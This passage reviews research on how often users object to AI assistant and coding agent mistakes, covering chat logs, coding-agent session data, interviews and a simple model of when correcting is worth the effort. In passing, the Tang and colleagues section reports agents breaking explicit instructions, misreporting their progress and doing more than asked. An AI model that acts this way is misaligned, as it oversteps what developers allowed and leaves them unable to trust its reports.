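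The automatic counts may also be too low. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had marked by hand in their conversations, and about four in ten of the messages it flagged contained no feedback, by the researchers' reading. People don't always agree about dissatisfaction either. Shi and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.50 between GPT-4 and human readers, and similar agreement among the human readers themselves.

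For ordinary multi-turn chats in WildChat, 9% of chats and 17% of follow-up messages are more useful figures than 92%. But neither measures how likely users are to object to a wrong answer, because both include people who got good answers. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and users object to every mistake, only 5% of its answers will draw an objection. A low complaint rate may therefore mean that users are reticent or that the assistant is usually right.

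### Objections to correct answers

Users also object to correct answers. *WildReward* mentions people who complained when a model correctly refused a sensitive request. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) makes a broader comparison, using cases where an assistant had either disagreed with a user's position or endorsed it. A language model judged whether the assistant was correct.

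| | Assistant correct | Assistant incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant disagreed with the user | 19.3% pushed back | 23.8% pushed back |
| Assistant endorsed the user's position | 7.2% pushed back | 12.2% pushed back |

An error by the assistant raised the rate of pushback by about five percentage points, while disagreement with the user raised it by about twelve. Users were therefore more likely to object when the assistant rightly contradicted them than when it wrongly agreed with them. The analysis was exploratory, and its results depend on how a model classified positions as correct or incorrect. If they hold up, a log of objections will underrepresent cases where the assistant endorsed a user's mistake and include quite a few objections from users who were wrong.

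The feedback is also often thin. According to *Feedback by Design*, most of the material in WildFeedback that is usable for training consists of short retries and follow-ups, with little detailed criticism. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried to train models on such messages.

### Refining a document without questioning it

More recently, Anthropic used its own models to classify 9,830 multi-turn conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026 (*The AI Fluency Index*, 2026). In 85.7% of them, users built on earlier answers to refine their work instead of accepting the first response and moving on.

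Refinement is a much broader category than pushback. It includes a manager asking for a shorter version of a good note, as well as one saying that the note gives the wrong day. The high figure shows that people who continue a conversation usually keep working on the same thing, not that 85.7% of them found fault with an answer.

Still, users in conversations with refinement were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning as users in other conversations, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Conversation length may explain some of this, since longer conversations give users more chances both to refine an answer and to find fault with it.

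The pattern changed in the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced an artifact, meaning a finished item such as a document, code or an interactive app. The table gives the differences from conversations without an artifact, in percentage points.

| What users did | Difference |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Refined the work | +9.7 |
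| Questioned Claude's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | −5.2 |

Users gave more instructions and asked fewer questions. They also refined their work more often, so a lack of engagement doesn't seem to explain the drop. People may have less reason to examine an answer that looks finished. That would make them less likely to notice an error, whatever they think about correcting machines.

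Anthropic gives two other explanations. Artifacts may more often involve tasks where facts matter less than appearance or function, such as designing an interface. Users may also check artifacts outside the chat, by running the code, trying the app or showing the draft to a colleague. If they find a mistake, they might report it in the chat or fix it themselves. Anthropic's data can't separate these explanations. The users in its sample were also probably early adopters, and the sample didn't include people who left after one answer.

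Users may question an assistant less without complaining less, as code illustrates. Code is a typical artifact, yet among the ten most common subjects in *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions*, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. A programmer may never ask the assistant to explain its reasoning but still report immediately that the program crashes. Someone who receives a polished market analysis has no equivalent test, and may have to know the market well to spot the errors.

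### Skilled users and visible failures

If noticing errors takes skill, skilled users should object more often. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, looked for this pattern in a larger release of WildChat. They sampled about 1,000 English-language chats per month from May 2023 to July 2025. They excluded chats that used a viral recipe for writing image prompts and chats from what appeared to be an automated agent in a gaming chat, which left 20,969.

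A model rated the user's fluency with AI in each chat as minimal, low, moderate or high. The most fluent users encountered more failures than the least fluent but were much more likely to react to them.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Chats with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Failures that were invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Average task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

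The remaining failures were mixed. Potts and Sudhof attribute fluent users' higher failure rate to the harder tasks they take on. Fluent users were also more likely to get part of what they wanted after a failure.

The contrast between 86% and 22% is smaller when counted per chat. Out of 100 chats, the least fluent users would have about 21 invisible failures and the most fluent about 14. The difference in visible failures is larger, at about 3 compared with 38. Most of the objections that come with high fluency are therefore about failures that the least fluent users don't have, at least according to the labels.

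The labels may exaggerate that difference. A model used to label failures will detect one more easily if the user has replied "that's wrong", and it might label the same answer a success if the user accepted it without comment. Users who object would then have higher recorded failure rates even if the assistant did no worse for them.

A more serious problem is that the model rated fluency from the same chats. Repeatedly refining answers was typical of high fluency, and passively accepting them was the strongest single sign of low or minimal fluency. Correcting the assistant therefore makes a user more likely to be rated highly, so we should expect highly rated users to correct it more often.

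Potts and Sudhof also ran a regression that held constant the length of the chat, the complexity of the task, the number of fluent behaviours and the subject. Fluency still predicted visible failures, so longer chats alone don't explain why fluent users object more. But the regression doesn't remove the overlap between the fluency rating and the outcome. A cleaner study would measure people's skill first, perhaps with a test, and then give them all the same faulty answers.

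In the regression, failures on more complex tasks were less likely to be visible when the other factors were held constant. This fits the idea that noticing mistakes is a major obstacle. Fluent users take on harder tasks, so even they may be unable to spot some of the AI's mistakes.

The paper also sorts users by how they work with the AI. "Augmentative" users go back and forth with it and assess its output, while "delegative" users hand over the task and tend to accept the result. The model classified 93% of high-fluency chats as augmentative, compared with under 1% of minimal-fluency chats. The distinction between the two styles resembles that between seeing an AI as a partner and seeing it as a tool. But the model inferred the style from users' behavior, not their beliefs, so the figures can't show that seeing an AI as a partner makes people object.

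### One user who restarts, then corrects

The counts treat each chat as a separate case, which hides what a single person may do across several. For *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis in linguistics, Erdal (2025) instead searched WildChat for conversations in which users kept objecting to an error, found 24, and analysed six closely. The sample shows what users try and how the chatbot responds, but it can't show how common objections are because he selected conversations that contained them.

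In one conversation from June 2023, a user asked ChatGPT for a paragraph on *Nancy B. v. Hôtel-Dieu de Québec*, a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment. ChatGPT wrote that the case concerned a woman who had been sterilised without her consent. The user replied with only the name of the case. ChatGPT gave much the same account again, and the user left without comment.

Within half a minute, someone at the same internet address opened a new chat and made the same request. This time ChatGPT described a 17-year-old whose Jehovah's Witness parents had refused to let her have blood transfusions. The user answered, "that is incorrect, this case was about the right to withdraw medical care". ChatGPT apologised, agreed, and wrote about a woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband wanted to let her die.

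The user objected again: "no she chose to withdraw care herself". ChatGPT thanked the user for the clarification, then wrongly said that the woman was in a coma and unable to make her own decisions. In the third correction, the user supplied about 175 words of accurate detail, which matched a published account of the case. ChatGPT finally got the story right by paraphrasing what the user had written.

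The second chat makes it likely that the user knew all along that the sterilisation story was false. Without it, a reader would have only a repeated case name followed by silence, and couldn't tell whether the user had spotted the error, lost interest or believed the answer. Erdal interprets the restart as treating the chatbot like a malfunctioning tool. He also suggests that the user may have understood that a new chat would clear away earlier text that could be confusing the model, in which case leaving silently was an attempt to fix the problem.

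The same person then spent several minutes correcting the chatbot in plain words, so if the restart reflects a view of the chatbot as a tool, that view didn't stop them from objecting. Erdal proposes the term "socioinstrument" for something people treat partly as a faulty device and partly as someone who can answer for mistakes. Another user in the thesis treats the chatbot both ways in one message. After several wrong links to a laptop support page, they complain that they thought "having a robot" would make life easier, and end with "mister".

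The court-case user's objections became less explicit once the answers were mostly right. When they asked for a paragraph on the moral complexity of the case, ChatGPT claimed that the woman's parents had opposed her decision, which contradicted the account the user had just given. The user asked for a new version without "any mention about family involvement" but didn't call the claim an error. When ChatGPT provided the new version, they wrote "thanks". Someone reading only those last messages would probably think the user had changed their mind about what to include and was satisfied with the result.

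## Do users object more when the AI is an agent doing work for them?

Developers who use coding agents appear to object far more often than people who use chat assistants. In one large public collection of sessions, they interrupted the agent or pushed back on about half of all turns. The size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as an objection. A stricter count, partly of the same sessions, gave 5 to 13 disputed problems per 100 user messages.

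A coding agent is a language model that can work directly on a programmer's files. If asked to fix a login page, it might read the code, edit three files, run the tests and report back before the programmer sends another message. A turn is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response.

### Interruptions and pushback in SWE-chat

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from developers who chose to publish their agent logs alongside their code. The September 2026 version contains more than 229,000 user messages from over 700 projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they pushed back in words after the agent finished.

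One user asked an agent to update a README, the file that introduces a project, and it began running installation commands instead. The user stopped it and resent the same request word for word. From an interruption like this, the agent can tell that something is wrong but not what.

Older figures of 5% and 41% still circulate. They come from the first release, in April 2026, which had less than a third as many sessions.

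A language model assigned each message one of four labels to identify pushback, based on the message and everything before it in the session.

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Adds missing information, clears up a misunderstanding or changes the requirements | "You changed the wrong file." |
| Rejection | Refuses or undoes the work without saying what to do instead | "Put it back the way it was." |
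| Failure report | Says that the result doesn't work | "It's still crashing." |
| No pushback | Asks a question, makes a routine adjustment or moves on | "Now add a login page." |

The "correction" label is broad enough to cover a message such as "on second thought, skip the tests", even if the agent did exactly what the user asked. The model labelling the messages was also instructed to lean towards pushback when an ambiguous message contained words such as "wrong", "undo" or "I said", and away from it when the message read like an ordinary next step.

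People can apply these labels fairly consistently. Two of the researchers independently labelled 90 messages, chose the same label for 80 of them (kappa 0.83), and agreed on whether the message was pushback for 85. The model was less reliable. On 100 messages whose labels the researchers had agreed on together, it chose the right label out of four 67% of the time and correctly separated pushback from everything else 79% of the time. GPT-5.4 scored somewhat higher (74% and 83%), but the researchers chose a much smaller model because running GPT-5.4 over whole transcripts was expensive.

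Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the overall rate could be more accurate than the individual labels. But if the model mislabels 21% of messages and all its mistakes are in the same direction, the true rate of pushback could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

SWE-chat also leaves out many of the developers who gave up on the agent. It includes a session only when the developer commits it (saves it to the project's history), and someone who abandons the agent's work entirely may never do that.

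Developers who stayed also corrected a lot of the agent's code by hand. In sessions where the researchers could trace the code, developers deleted about 30% of what the agent had written before committing the rest. Of 100 deletions the researchers checked, 92 involved code that never reappeared in any form. Presumably some developers told the agent what was wrong with that code, and others just removed it.

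### Counting problems instead of messages

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for distinct problems that developers had objected to. They combined SWE-chat's first release with a larger set of logs from another recording tool, for a total of 20,574 sessions. A language model read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes of mismatch between the agent and the developer. A second pass removed nearly half of them, often because the model had flagged the agent's behaviour as a problem when the developer had shown no dissatisfaction.

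That left 16,118 episodes, or about 5 per 100 user messages in command-line sessions and 13 per 100 in sessions inside a code editor. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions came from SWE-chat, where Baumann and colleagues had found pushback in 41% of turns, about eight times the command-line rate found here.

Missed episodes probably don't explain much of this, since human reviewers of 30 sessions gave the search an average of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness. A more likely explanation is that one episode can contain several complaints about the same bug, and that many of SWE-chat's "corrections" are mild changes of direction.

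The definition matters just as much when comparing agents with chat.

| Study | Setting | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Multi-turn WildChat | Messages showing dissatisfaction | 4.4% |
| *WildReward* | WildChat | Follow-up messages with a negative reaction | 17% |
| Tang and colleagues | Command-line agents | Disputed problems per 100 user messages | 5 |
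| Tang and colleagues | Agents in code editors | Disputed problems per 100 user messages | 13 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code | Turns followed by pushback | 45.7% |

Developers and chat users object at similar rates by the narrowest count for each setting, but there is a nearly threefold gap by the broader counts. Applying one set of labels to both kinds of log would give a much better answer.

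Tang and colleagues also recorded what the developers objected to. In 38% of episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction, for instance by asking for confirmation after being told not to. It had misread the request in 27%, misreported its progress in 23% and written faulty code in 18%. Some episodes fell into more than one category. A developer who spots a small bug may just fix it, so agents don't necessarily break instructions more often than they write bad code.

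Only 9.33% of the episodes ended in a visible resolution. Of those, the agent resolved 91.49% after an explicit correction and 2.99% without prompting, and the developer took over to resolve the other 5.52%.

The outcome of the other nine in ten episodes is unknown, and they shouldn't be counted as unsolved, because developers often move on to the next task without saying that a bug is gone. The 91.49% is also partly a result of the method. Tang and colleagues found the episodes by looking for pushback, so mistakes that an agent caught before anyone complained would usually be missing from the data.

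The method also cannot detect developers who rejected or repaired the agent's work without saying so. The 5.52% includes only people who mentioned in the chat that they had taken over. That share was highest, at 13%, when the agent had done more than the developer asked. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse. If so, developers may stay silent more because the button is convenient than because of anything they believe about the agent.

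### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, so they could also object by refusing a command before it ran. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned these requests off, using full automatic approval, in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% among new users.

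Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users who check every command have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Anyone who signed up after mid-September 2025 and reached 750 sessions by the following February also averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually attentive from the start.

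Users who answer fewer approval requests don't necessarily correct the AI less, because they rarely rejected those requests anyway. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The high approval rate is partly expected, since most permission requests are for harmless commands, but the contrast suggests that users object much more readily when they have a real decision to make.

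SWE-chat shows a similar pattern. Presenting a finished plan accounted for 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Many users evidently read the plan and stopped the agent before it could change any code.

Not all interruptions are objections. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves. Counting every interruption as corrective feedback would therefore overstate how often users found fault with the work.

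Users may also intervene less because the agent is doing better work. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### How often agents ask first

An agent can also get a correction by asking a question, so the user doesn't have to object. Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. But in SWE-chat, the agent asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues call the difference surprising.

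The two counts may cover different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate these stops with Claude Code's dedicated feature for asking the user questions. If their count relies on that feature, it leaves out questions Claude asked in ordinary replies. Anthropic's category seems broader. It includes stops to offer a choice between approaches (35%, the most common reason), gather test results (21%), and request passwords or access (12%). The users also differ, and SWE-chat's developers may have left less for the agent to ask about.

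Both sources suggest that agents ask users questions more often when the work is more demanding. Anthropic found that Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In SWE-chat, agents asked in 6.8% of turns that involved writing or changing code, compared with 2.7% of turns that involved explaining or testing it. A low rate of objection could therefore mean that the agent resolved its doubts with the user before acting.

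### Novices who give up

People who know little about a task seem more likely to leave when an agent gets stuck. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model rated how well each user understood the task, rather than their skill as a programmer. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce.

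Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A session counted as troubled if it showed strong evidence of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. It counted as abandoned if it also failed completely and produced no code. These figures are adjusted for the type and estimated value of the work, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

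Abandoning a session is similar to leaving without complaint, but some of these users may have complained several times first, and their complaints may even be why the session counted as troubled. The expertise rating partly depended on whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so it has the same weakness as the fluency rating in Potts and Sudhof's study of chats.

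Experts' troubled sessions also involved more valuable, and probably harder, work. Anthropic says this may explain part of the gap in how well people recover from trouble. But people would normally be more likely to give up on harder problems, so the difference in persistence on equally hard problems could be larger than the observed one.

SWE-chat probably underrepresents novices who gave up, because abandoned sessions may never enter the collection. A rate based on the developers who remain will therefore be too high for users in general.

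### Testing recorded objections on a new agent

In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) examined what users' recorded objections reveal about how they would treat a different agent. They built a simulated user from each of 89 real sessions that contained pushback. A language model played the user, guided by a list of what the real person had wanted, what would satisfy each request and what had prompted it. For example, if the real user had complained that the agent saved its changes too early, the simulated user would make that complaint only if the new agent did the same.

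The researchers replayed each session with one agent told to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another told to avoid them. They scored each replay on how many of the user's goals the agent met and how many messages the user had to send. The agent that avoided the disputed actions won 66.3% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With three simpler kinds of simulated user, it won 51% to 56%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

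This suggests that the objections contain information that could improve another agent's work. It is weaker evidence that the users were right to object, because the simulated users judged the agents by standards taken from the same recordings, and agents scored lower if they provoked extra complaints.

Real pushback depends closely on what an agent has just done, as results from one of the simpler simulators show. It could vary when it sent the real user's recorded messages, but not their content or order, so it often had no suitable message when the new agent did something different. In 96% of replays, it let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, compared with under 6% for the simulator that worked from the user's goals.

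Users in the recordings also rarely changed their minds outright. Only six of the 491 separate requests that Kim and colleagues identified came with a condition under which the user would drop the request, such as learning that another approach was better. That is somewhat reassuring about SWE-chat's broad "correction" label, but smaller adjustments to a request could still be common.

Kim and colleagues also had 16 people replay their own sessions. Participants said 49% of the simulated replies sounded like them, 38% partly did and 13% did not. Three people said their simulated self kept insisting on something they would have let go. Real users may drop an objection they still hold, although three people are very little evidence.

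The simulations can't measure how often this happens, because they treat anything the real user didn't object to as acceptable. They also can't include tests people ran or edits they made outside the conversation. Kim and colleagues selected only sessions with pushback, so their results don't cover developers who never object.

### Why the rates are higher than in chat

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford study of about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, found friction in 49.7% of them. This is not directly comparable to SWE-chat's 50.2%, which is the share of turns with an interruption or pushback. The Stanford figure is a share of conversations, and it counts any difficulty or misunderstanding, whether or not the user objected. If each turn independently had a 50.2% chance of an interruption or pushback, 97% of five-turn sessions would contain at least one.

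The kind of work may explain some of the gap. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) notes that WildChat skews towards casual and creative use, unlike Anthropic's own traffic. People may tolerate a mediocre poem more readily than a mistake in software they have to maintain.

The stop control explains little of the gap, at least directly. Without interruptions, users in SWE-chat would still push back in 45.7% of turns, well above *WildReward*'s 17% for chat.

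The effect of studying expert volunteers is harder to judge. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", someone with a stable goal who keeps correcting the details. But these volunteers don't seem to interrupt unusually often. Their rate of 4.5% is slightly below the 5% to 9% that Anthropic found among Claude Code users generally. No comparable figure exists for objections in words, which make up most of the total.

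Longer sessions give users more chances to object. SWE-chat sessions average about 13 user messages, while most WildChat conversations have only one. Comparing only follow-up messages removes some of this difference, and the gap in objections remains, although satisfied users still tend to leave early.

The best-supported explanation is that coding errors are easier to see, as when a program crashes, a test fails or a button appears in the wrong place. In SWE-chat, pushback reached 74% for work on the visible parts of websites and apps. It was also more common after requests to write or change code than after requests to explain or test it. Both results could also have other causes, because people have strong preferences about how a page looks and writing code gives an agent more chances to make mistakes.

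In WildChat, a dataset of ordinary chats, software development was also the common subject most closely linked to visible failures. Those users had neither a coding agent nor a publicly shared project log, so features unique to coding agents can't explain the pattern, though programmers may be more critical than other chat users.

The developers in SWE-chat pushed back at about the same rate whether the agent had written virtually all of the code they committed or none of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who delegate to a machine just accept or discard what it produces. But the share of code an agent writes doesn't show whether its user sees it as a tool or a partner. There was also no comparison with a human programmer doing the same work, so the developers might have objected even more to a colleague.

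## Why do dissatisfied users say nothing, and is the tool view to blame?

Users give mostly practical reasons for not correcting an assistant. Corrections take effort and often fail, and starting again is easy. Some users don't know that they can object. Seeing the assistant as a tool may also make users less likely to object, but the experiments that changed how people saw an assistant measured their attitudes or their willingness to answer questions, not how often they objected.

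### What users say stops them

*Feedback by Design* interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven came from large technology companies or universities and used assistants for demanding work such as coding, research and image editing. The other five, who included school teachers, retired people and house-helpers, mostly asked factual questions or wanted help with clothes, languages or medical problems.

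The most common complaint, from ten of the 16, was that the assistant lost track of what the user had originally wanted. The researchers list several ways the experienced users coped when something went wrong: eight sent the request again, six accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves, five restarted the conversation and four tried a different model. One of the eight who sent the request again put it down to "sheer laziness".

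The five inexperienced users were especially likely to give up. Four of them hadn't known they could give feedback, and three said ChatGPT had never asked for any. It isn't clear whether they were thinking of typed corrections, the thumbs-down button or both. Either way, objecting had never occurred to them as an option, so they hadn't decided against it.

The researchers organised these accounts using four principles of cooperative conversation from the philosopher Paul Grice: be relevant, be truthful, be clear, and give the right amount of information. They marked each place in the interviews where the assistant or the user broke a principle, and derived four barriers to good feedback from these violations.

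| Barrier | What the assistant does | How the user responds |
|---|---|---|
| Common ground | Drifts from the goal or ignores a stated requirement | Restarts the chat or does the job alone |
| Verifiability | Invents facts or sources, or gives outdated information | Skims the answer or passes it on unchecked |
| Communication | Apologises without changing anything, or fails to ask what an unclear request means | Gives a vague instruction, or can't put the problem into words |
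| Informativeness | Skips part of the request, or makes changes nobody asked for | Sends "try again" or "that's not right" with no details |

In each row, the assistant's behaviour makes the user's response more likely, and that response gives the assistant less information. One participant found that the assistant began reusing its earlier answers after two or three rounds of feedback. Another hesitated to comment on code without naming the exact files to change, because a vaguer comment could lead the assistant to break something else. A third said they probably wouldn't attempt a task again after learning that it took seven prompts to get right.

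Users also can't see whether the assistant has understood a correction. Seven participants contrasted it with a person, whose face would show confusion. If an assistant apologises and then repeats the mistake, the apology suggests that it understood, at least until the user reads the new answer.

The verifiability barrier often prevents users from becoming dissatisfied in the first place, while the other three discourage users who know something is wrong from saying so. A user who skims a list of references and misses the invented one doesn't yet know there is anything to complain about.

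None of the four depends on what users think an AI is. *Feedback by Design* does say that people using ordinary ChatGPT in a later experiment treated it as a tool to be instructed, and that they sent requests again or gave up when instructions failed. But this is the researchers' description of behaviour. They didn't measure whether participants saw ChatGPT as a tool, so the description can't show that this view caused the behaviour.

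The researchers also assume that people readily give each other good feedback, but they interviewed nobody about human helpers. The assumption is doubtful, given how rarely people spoke up in Abi-Esber and colleagues' field study. Some of the barriers would arise with a human assistant too, such as the difficulty of explaining why a paragraph reads badly.

### Users who lower their expectations

A user who has learned what an assistant can't do may stop asking for it, which leaves neither a failure nor an objection in the log. Apple researchers looked for this pattern among people using a voice assistant on their phones (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023, *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*). They began with about 14,000 users in August 2021, picked one request from each, had human reviewers judge whether the reply was helpful, and checked when the user next came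 back. The reviewers judged about 80% of the replies helpful.

Unhelpful replies delayed people's return to the assistant. The effect was largest after about 24 hours, when people who had received an unhelpful reply were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have used the assistant again. It was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The researchers suggest that a failure may discourage people from repeating a daily task, such as asking for directions to work, at the same hour over the next few days.

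The researchers did not assign unhelpful replies at random, so the 3.2 points could partly reflect differences between users. They adjusted for the device, the type of request, the time of day and how active each user had been, but people who ask awkward questions may differ in other ways from people who ask about the weather.

To study longer-term changes, Xiu and colleagues followed 5,000 users over six months and measured how unusual their requests were. Their measure, perplexity, is higher when the wording is harder for a language model to predict. "Will it rain today" scores 5.9, and a question about the barometric pressure in a particular place scores 27.1. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply to a high-perplexity request as to a low-perplexity one.

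In their first month, new users' requests had an average perplexity 30% higher than those of existing users. The difference then gradually disappeared. Requests from new users who soon stopped using the assistant had an average perplexity of 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed.

Individual users may have converged by simplifying their requests, or the people with unusual requests may have left, which would lower the average even if nobody changed how they spoke. Xiu and colleagues think both happened, but their averages don't show how much each contributed. Interviews from other research support the idea that individuals adapt. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who repeatedly ran into the limits of assistants such as Siri fell back on simple tasks they were sure the assistants could handle.

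Both responses make an assistant look better than it is. Xiu and colleagues give an example in which 60% of users are satisfied and the dissatisfied are 30 percentage points less likely to return. If all the satisfied users come back, 88 of every 100 users remain, 60 of them satisfied, and a survey of active users would show 68% satisfaction. The gap they measured was much smaller, at 3.2 points, and the same calculation then gives 61%. One bad reply therefore distorts a survey very little, though repeated failures could distort it more.

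Voice assistants of that period handled a limited range of requests, so users who narrowed theirs were mostly being realistic. They didn't need to think of the assistant as a tool to conclude that it couldn't answer a question about barometric pressure. People who try a modern chatbot may rule out fewer requests, or they may still assume it has the limits they found in an older product.

### When is it worth speaking up?

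Organisational psychologists have found that people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefits to outweigh the costs in effort, time and social discomfort. This can be written as a simple rule. A user speaks up if

p·g − k + f > e

where p is the chance that a correction works, g is what the user gains if it does, k is the effort of making it, f is the benefit to future work, and e is the value of a silent exit, such as starting a new chat.

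Suppose an assistant drafts a report for a manager and muddles one section. Explaining the problem would take her 2 minutes, with a 40% chance of getting a correction that saves her 10 minutes. On average, explaining would save her 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 minutes. If opening a new chat would save her 3 minutes on average, she does that instead and doesn't mention the problem.

Now suppose a colleague wrote the draft and will remember the correction, saving her another 4 minutes on later reports. Speaking up is then worth 6 minutes, so she does it. The figures are only illustrative, but the same person could reasonably correct a colleague and abandon a chatbot over the same mistake.

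| Situation | p | f | e | Value of speaking | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that won't remember | 0.4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | Leaves |
| Colleague who will remember | 0.4 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Speaks |
| Chatbot that takes correction better | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Speaks |
| Chatbot that is harder to restart | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Speaks |
| Chatbot that rarely takes correction | 0.1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | Leaves |

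(In every row, g is 10 and k is 2.)

In the rule, the tool view mainly affects f. People don't expect a hammer to learn from correction, and someone who thinks of an assistant the same way will see no future benefit in correcting it. But f can be zero for other reasons. If an assistant keeps no memory between chats, a user who expects no lasting benefit from correcting it is right. The same reasoning applies to people, since that user would have little reason to train a temporary worker who leaves that evening.

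A low p can keep people silent even without the tool view. In the last row of the table, the manager would stay silent even if a silent exit were worth nothing, because she expects to gain too little to justify the effort of explaining the problem. Whether the tool view contributes to her low estimate depends on where that estimate comes from. She may have watched several corrections fail, in which case she is drawing on experience, but if she has never tried and assumes that a machine can't take correction, the tool view is affecting p as well as f. Her silence looks the same in a chat log in both cases.

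The third row bears on whether the hypothesis will hold as models improve. As models get better at using corrections, p rises, and users may object more without changing their minds about what an AI is. But better models also make silent exits more valuable, because a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed. Whether users object more will depend on whether models improve faster at using corrections or at succeeding on a fresh attempt.

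The rule covers only people who have noticed a problem and know they can mention it. It also doesn't account for the damage a correction can do, which the programmer who feared for the rest of the code pointed out, or for people who complain with little hope of a result. For example, one participant usually yelled at the assistant three or four times before starting a new chat.

### Explanations that don't need the tool view

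People who haven't noticed an error will stay silent whatever they think of the assistant. Four interviewees in *Feedback by Design* described checking answers only roughly, and one of them said that when short of time they copied and pasted the output without thinking about feedback. If unnoticed errors are the main reason users don't object, users should object more when the errors are pointed out. The coding logs fit this explanation fairly well, since users in them often pushed back on visible mistakes.

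For people who know an answer is wrong, a better explanation for their silence is that they expect a correction to fail. Corti and Gillespie's participants had good reason to expect this from Cleverbot, and the experienced users in the interviews seem to have learned to expect it from newer assistants. One stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another dropped a task if it wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

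People who think correcting a tool is pointless should be quiet from the start, while people who learn that corrections don't work should object at first and then stop. The experienced users mostly describe objecting and then stopping. The inexperienced users were quiet from the start, but they said this was because they didn't know they could give feedback. These are 16 people's recollections, so they can't show which pattern is more common among users in general.

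Easy restarts alone could explain much of the difference between the corrective feedback people give humans and the feedback they give AI. Even a user who sees both as partners can open a new chat with one click, but would find it awkward to walk out of a conversation with a colleague. An experiment that compares human and AI partners needs to make them equally easy to abandon, or its results will partly reflect differences in how easy they are to leave.

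The user in Erdal's thesis began correcting ChatGPT after trying the easier option, restarting it, and still getting the wrong answer. The switch took half a minute, so their view of the chatbot probably hadn't changed.

If being able to restart makes users less likely to object, they should object more when restarting would lose more of their work. Interviewees complained that they might have to spend hours giving an assistant the right context or else begin again, so users should be more reluctant to abandon a long conversation than a short one. Long chats in the logs do contain more objections, but this is weak evidence because satisfied users also tend to finish early.

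### Politeness to computers

Users might also keep quiet to be polite. If so, they hold back because they treat the assistant as a social partner, which is close to the opposite of treating it as a tool.

The classic evidence comes from *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999). Its experiment drew on students' tendency to judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks about it than when someone else does. Thirty Stanford students worked with a computer that taught them facts, tested them and then praised its own teaching. Each then rated the computer on the same machine, on an identical machine in another room, or on paper.

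Students rated a computer higher when they gave the ratings on that computer than when they used a different one. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reports averages of 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other. CASA, short for "computers are social actors", is the theory that people automatically apply social rules to computers. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less between students, which the original researchers took as a sign of white lies.

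Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 participants at a Dutch university, following the original scripts but leaving out the paper questionnaire. This time the average was 5.7 on both machines. With a sample this large, a politeness effect of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely. The original difference was around one and a half standard deviations, based on only 20 students.

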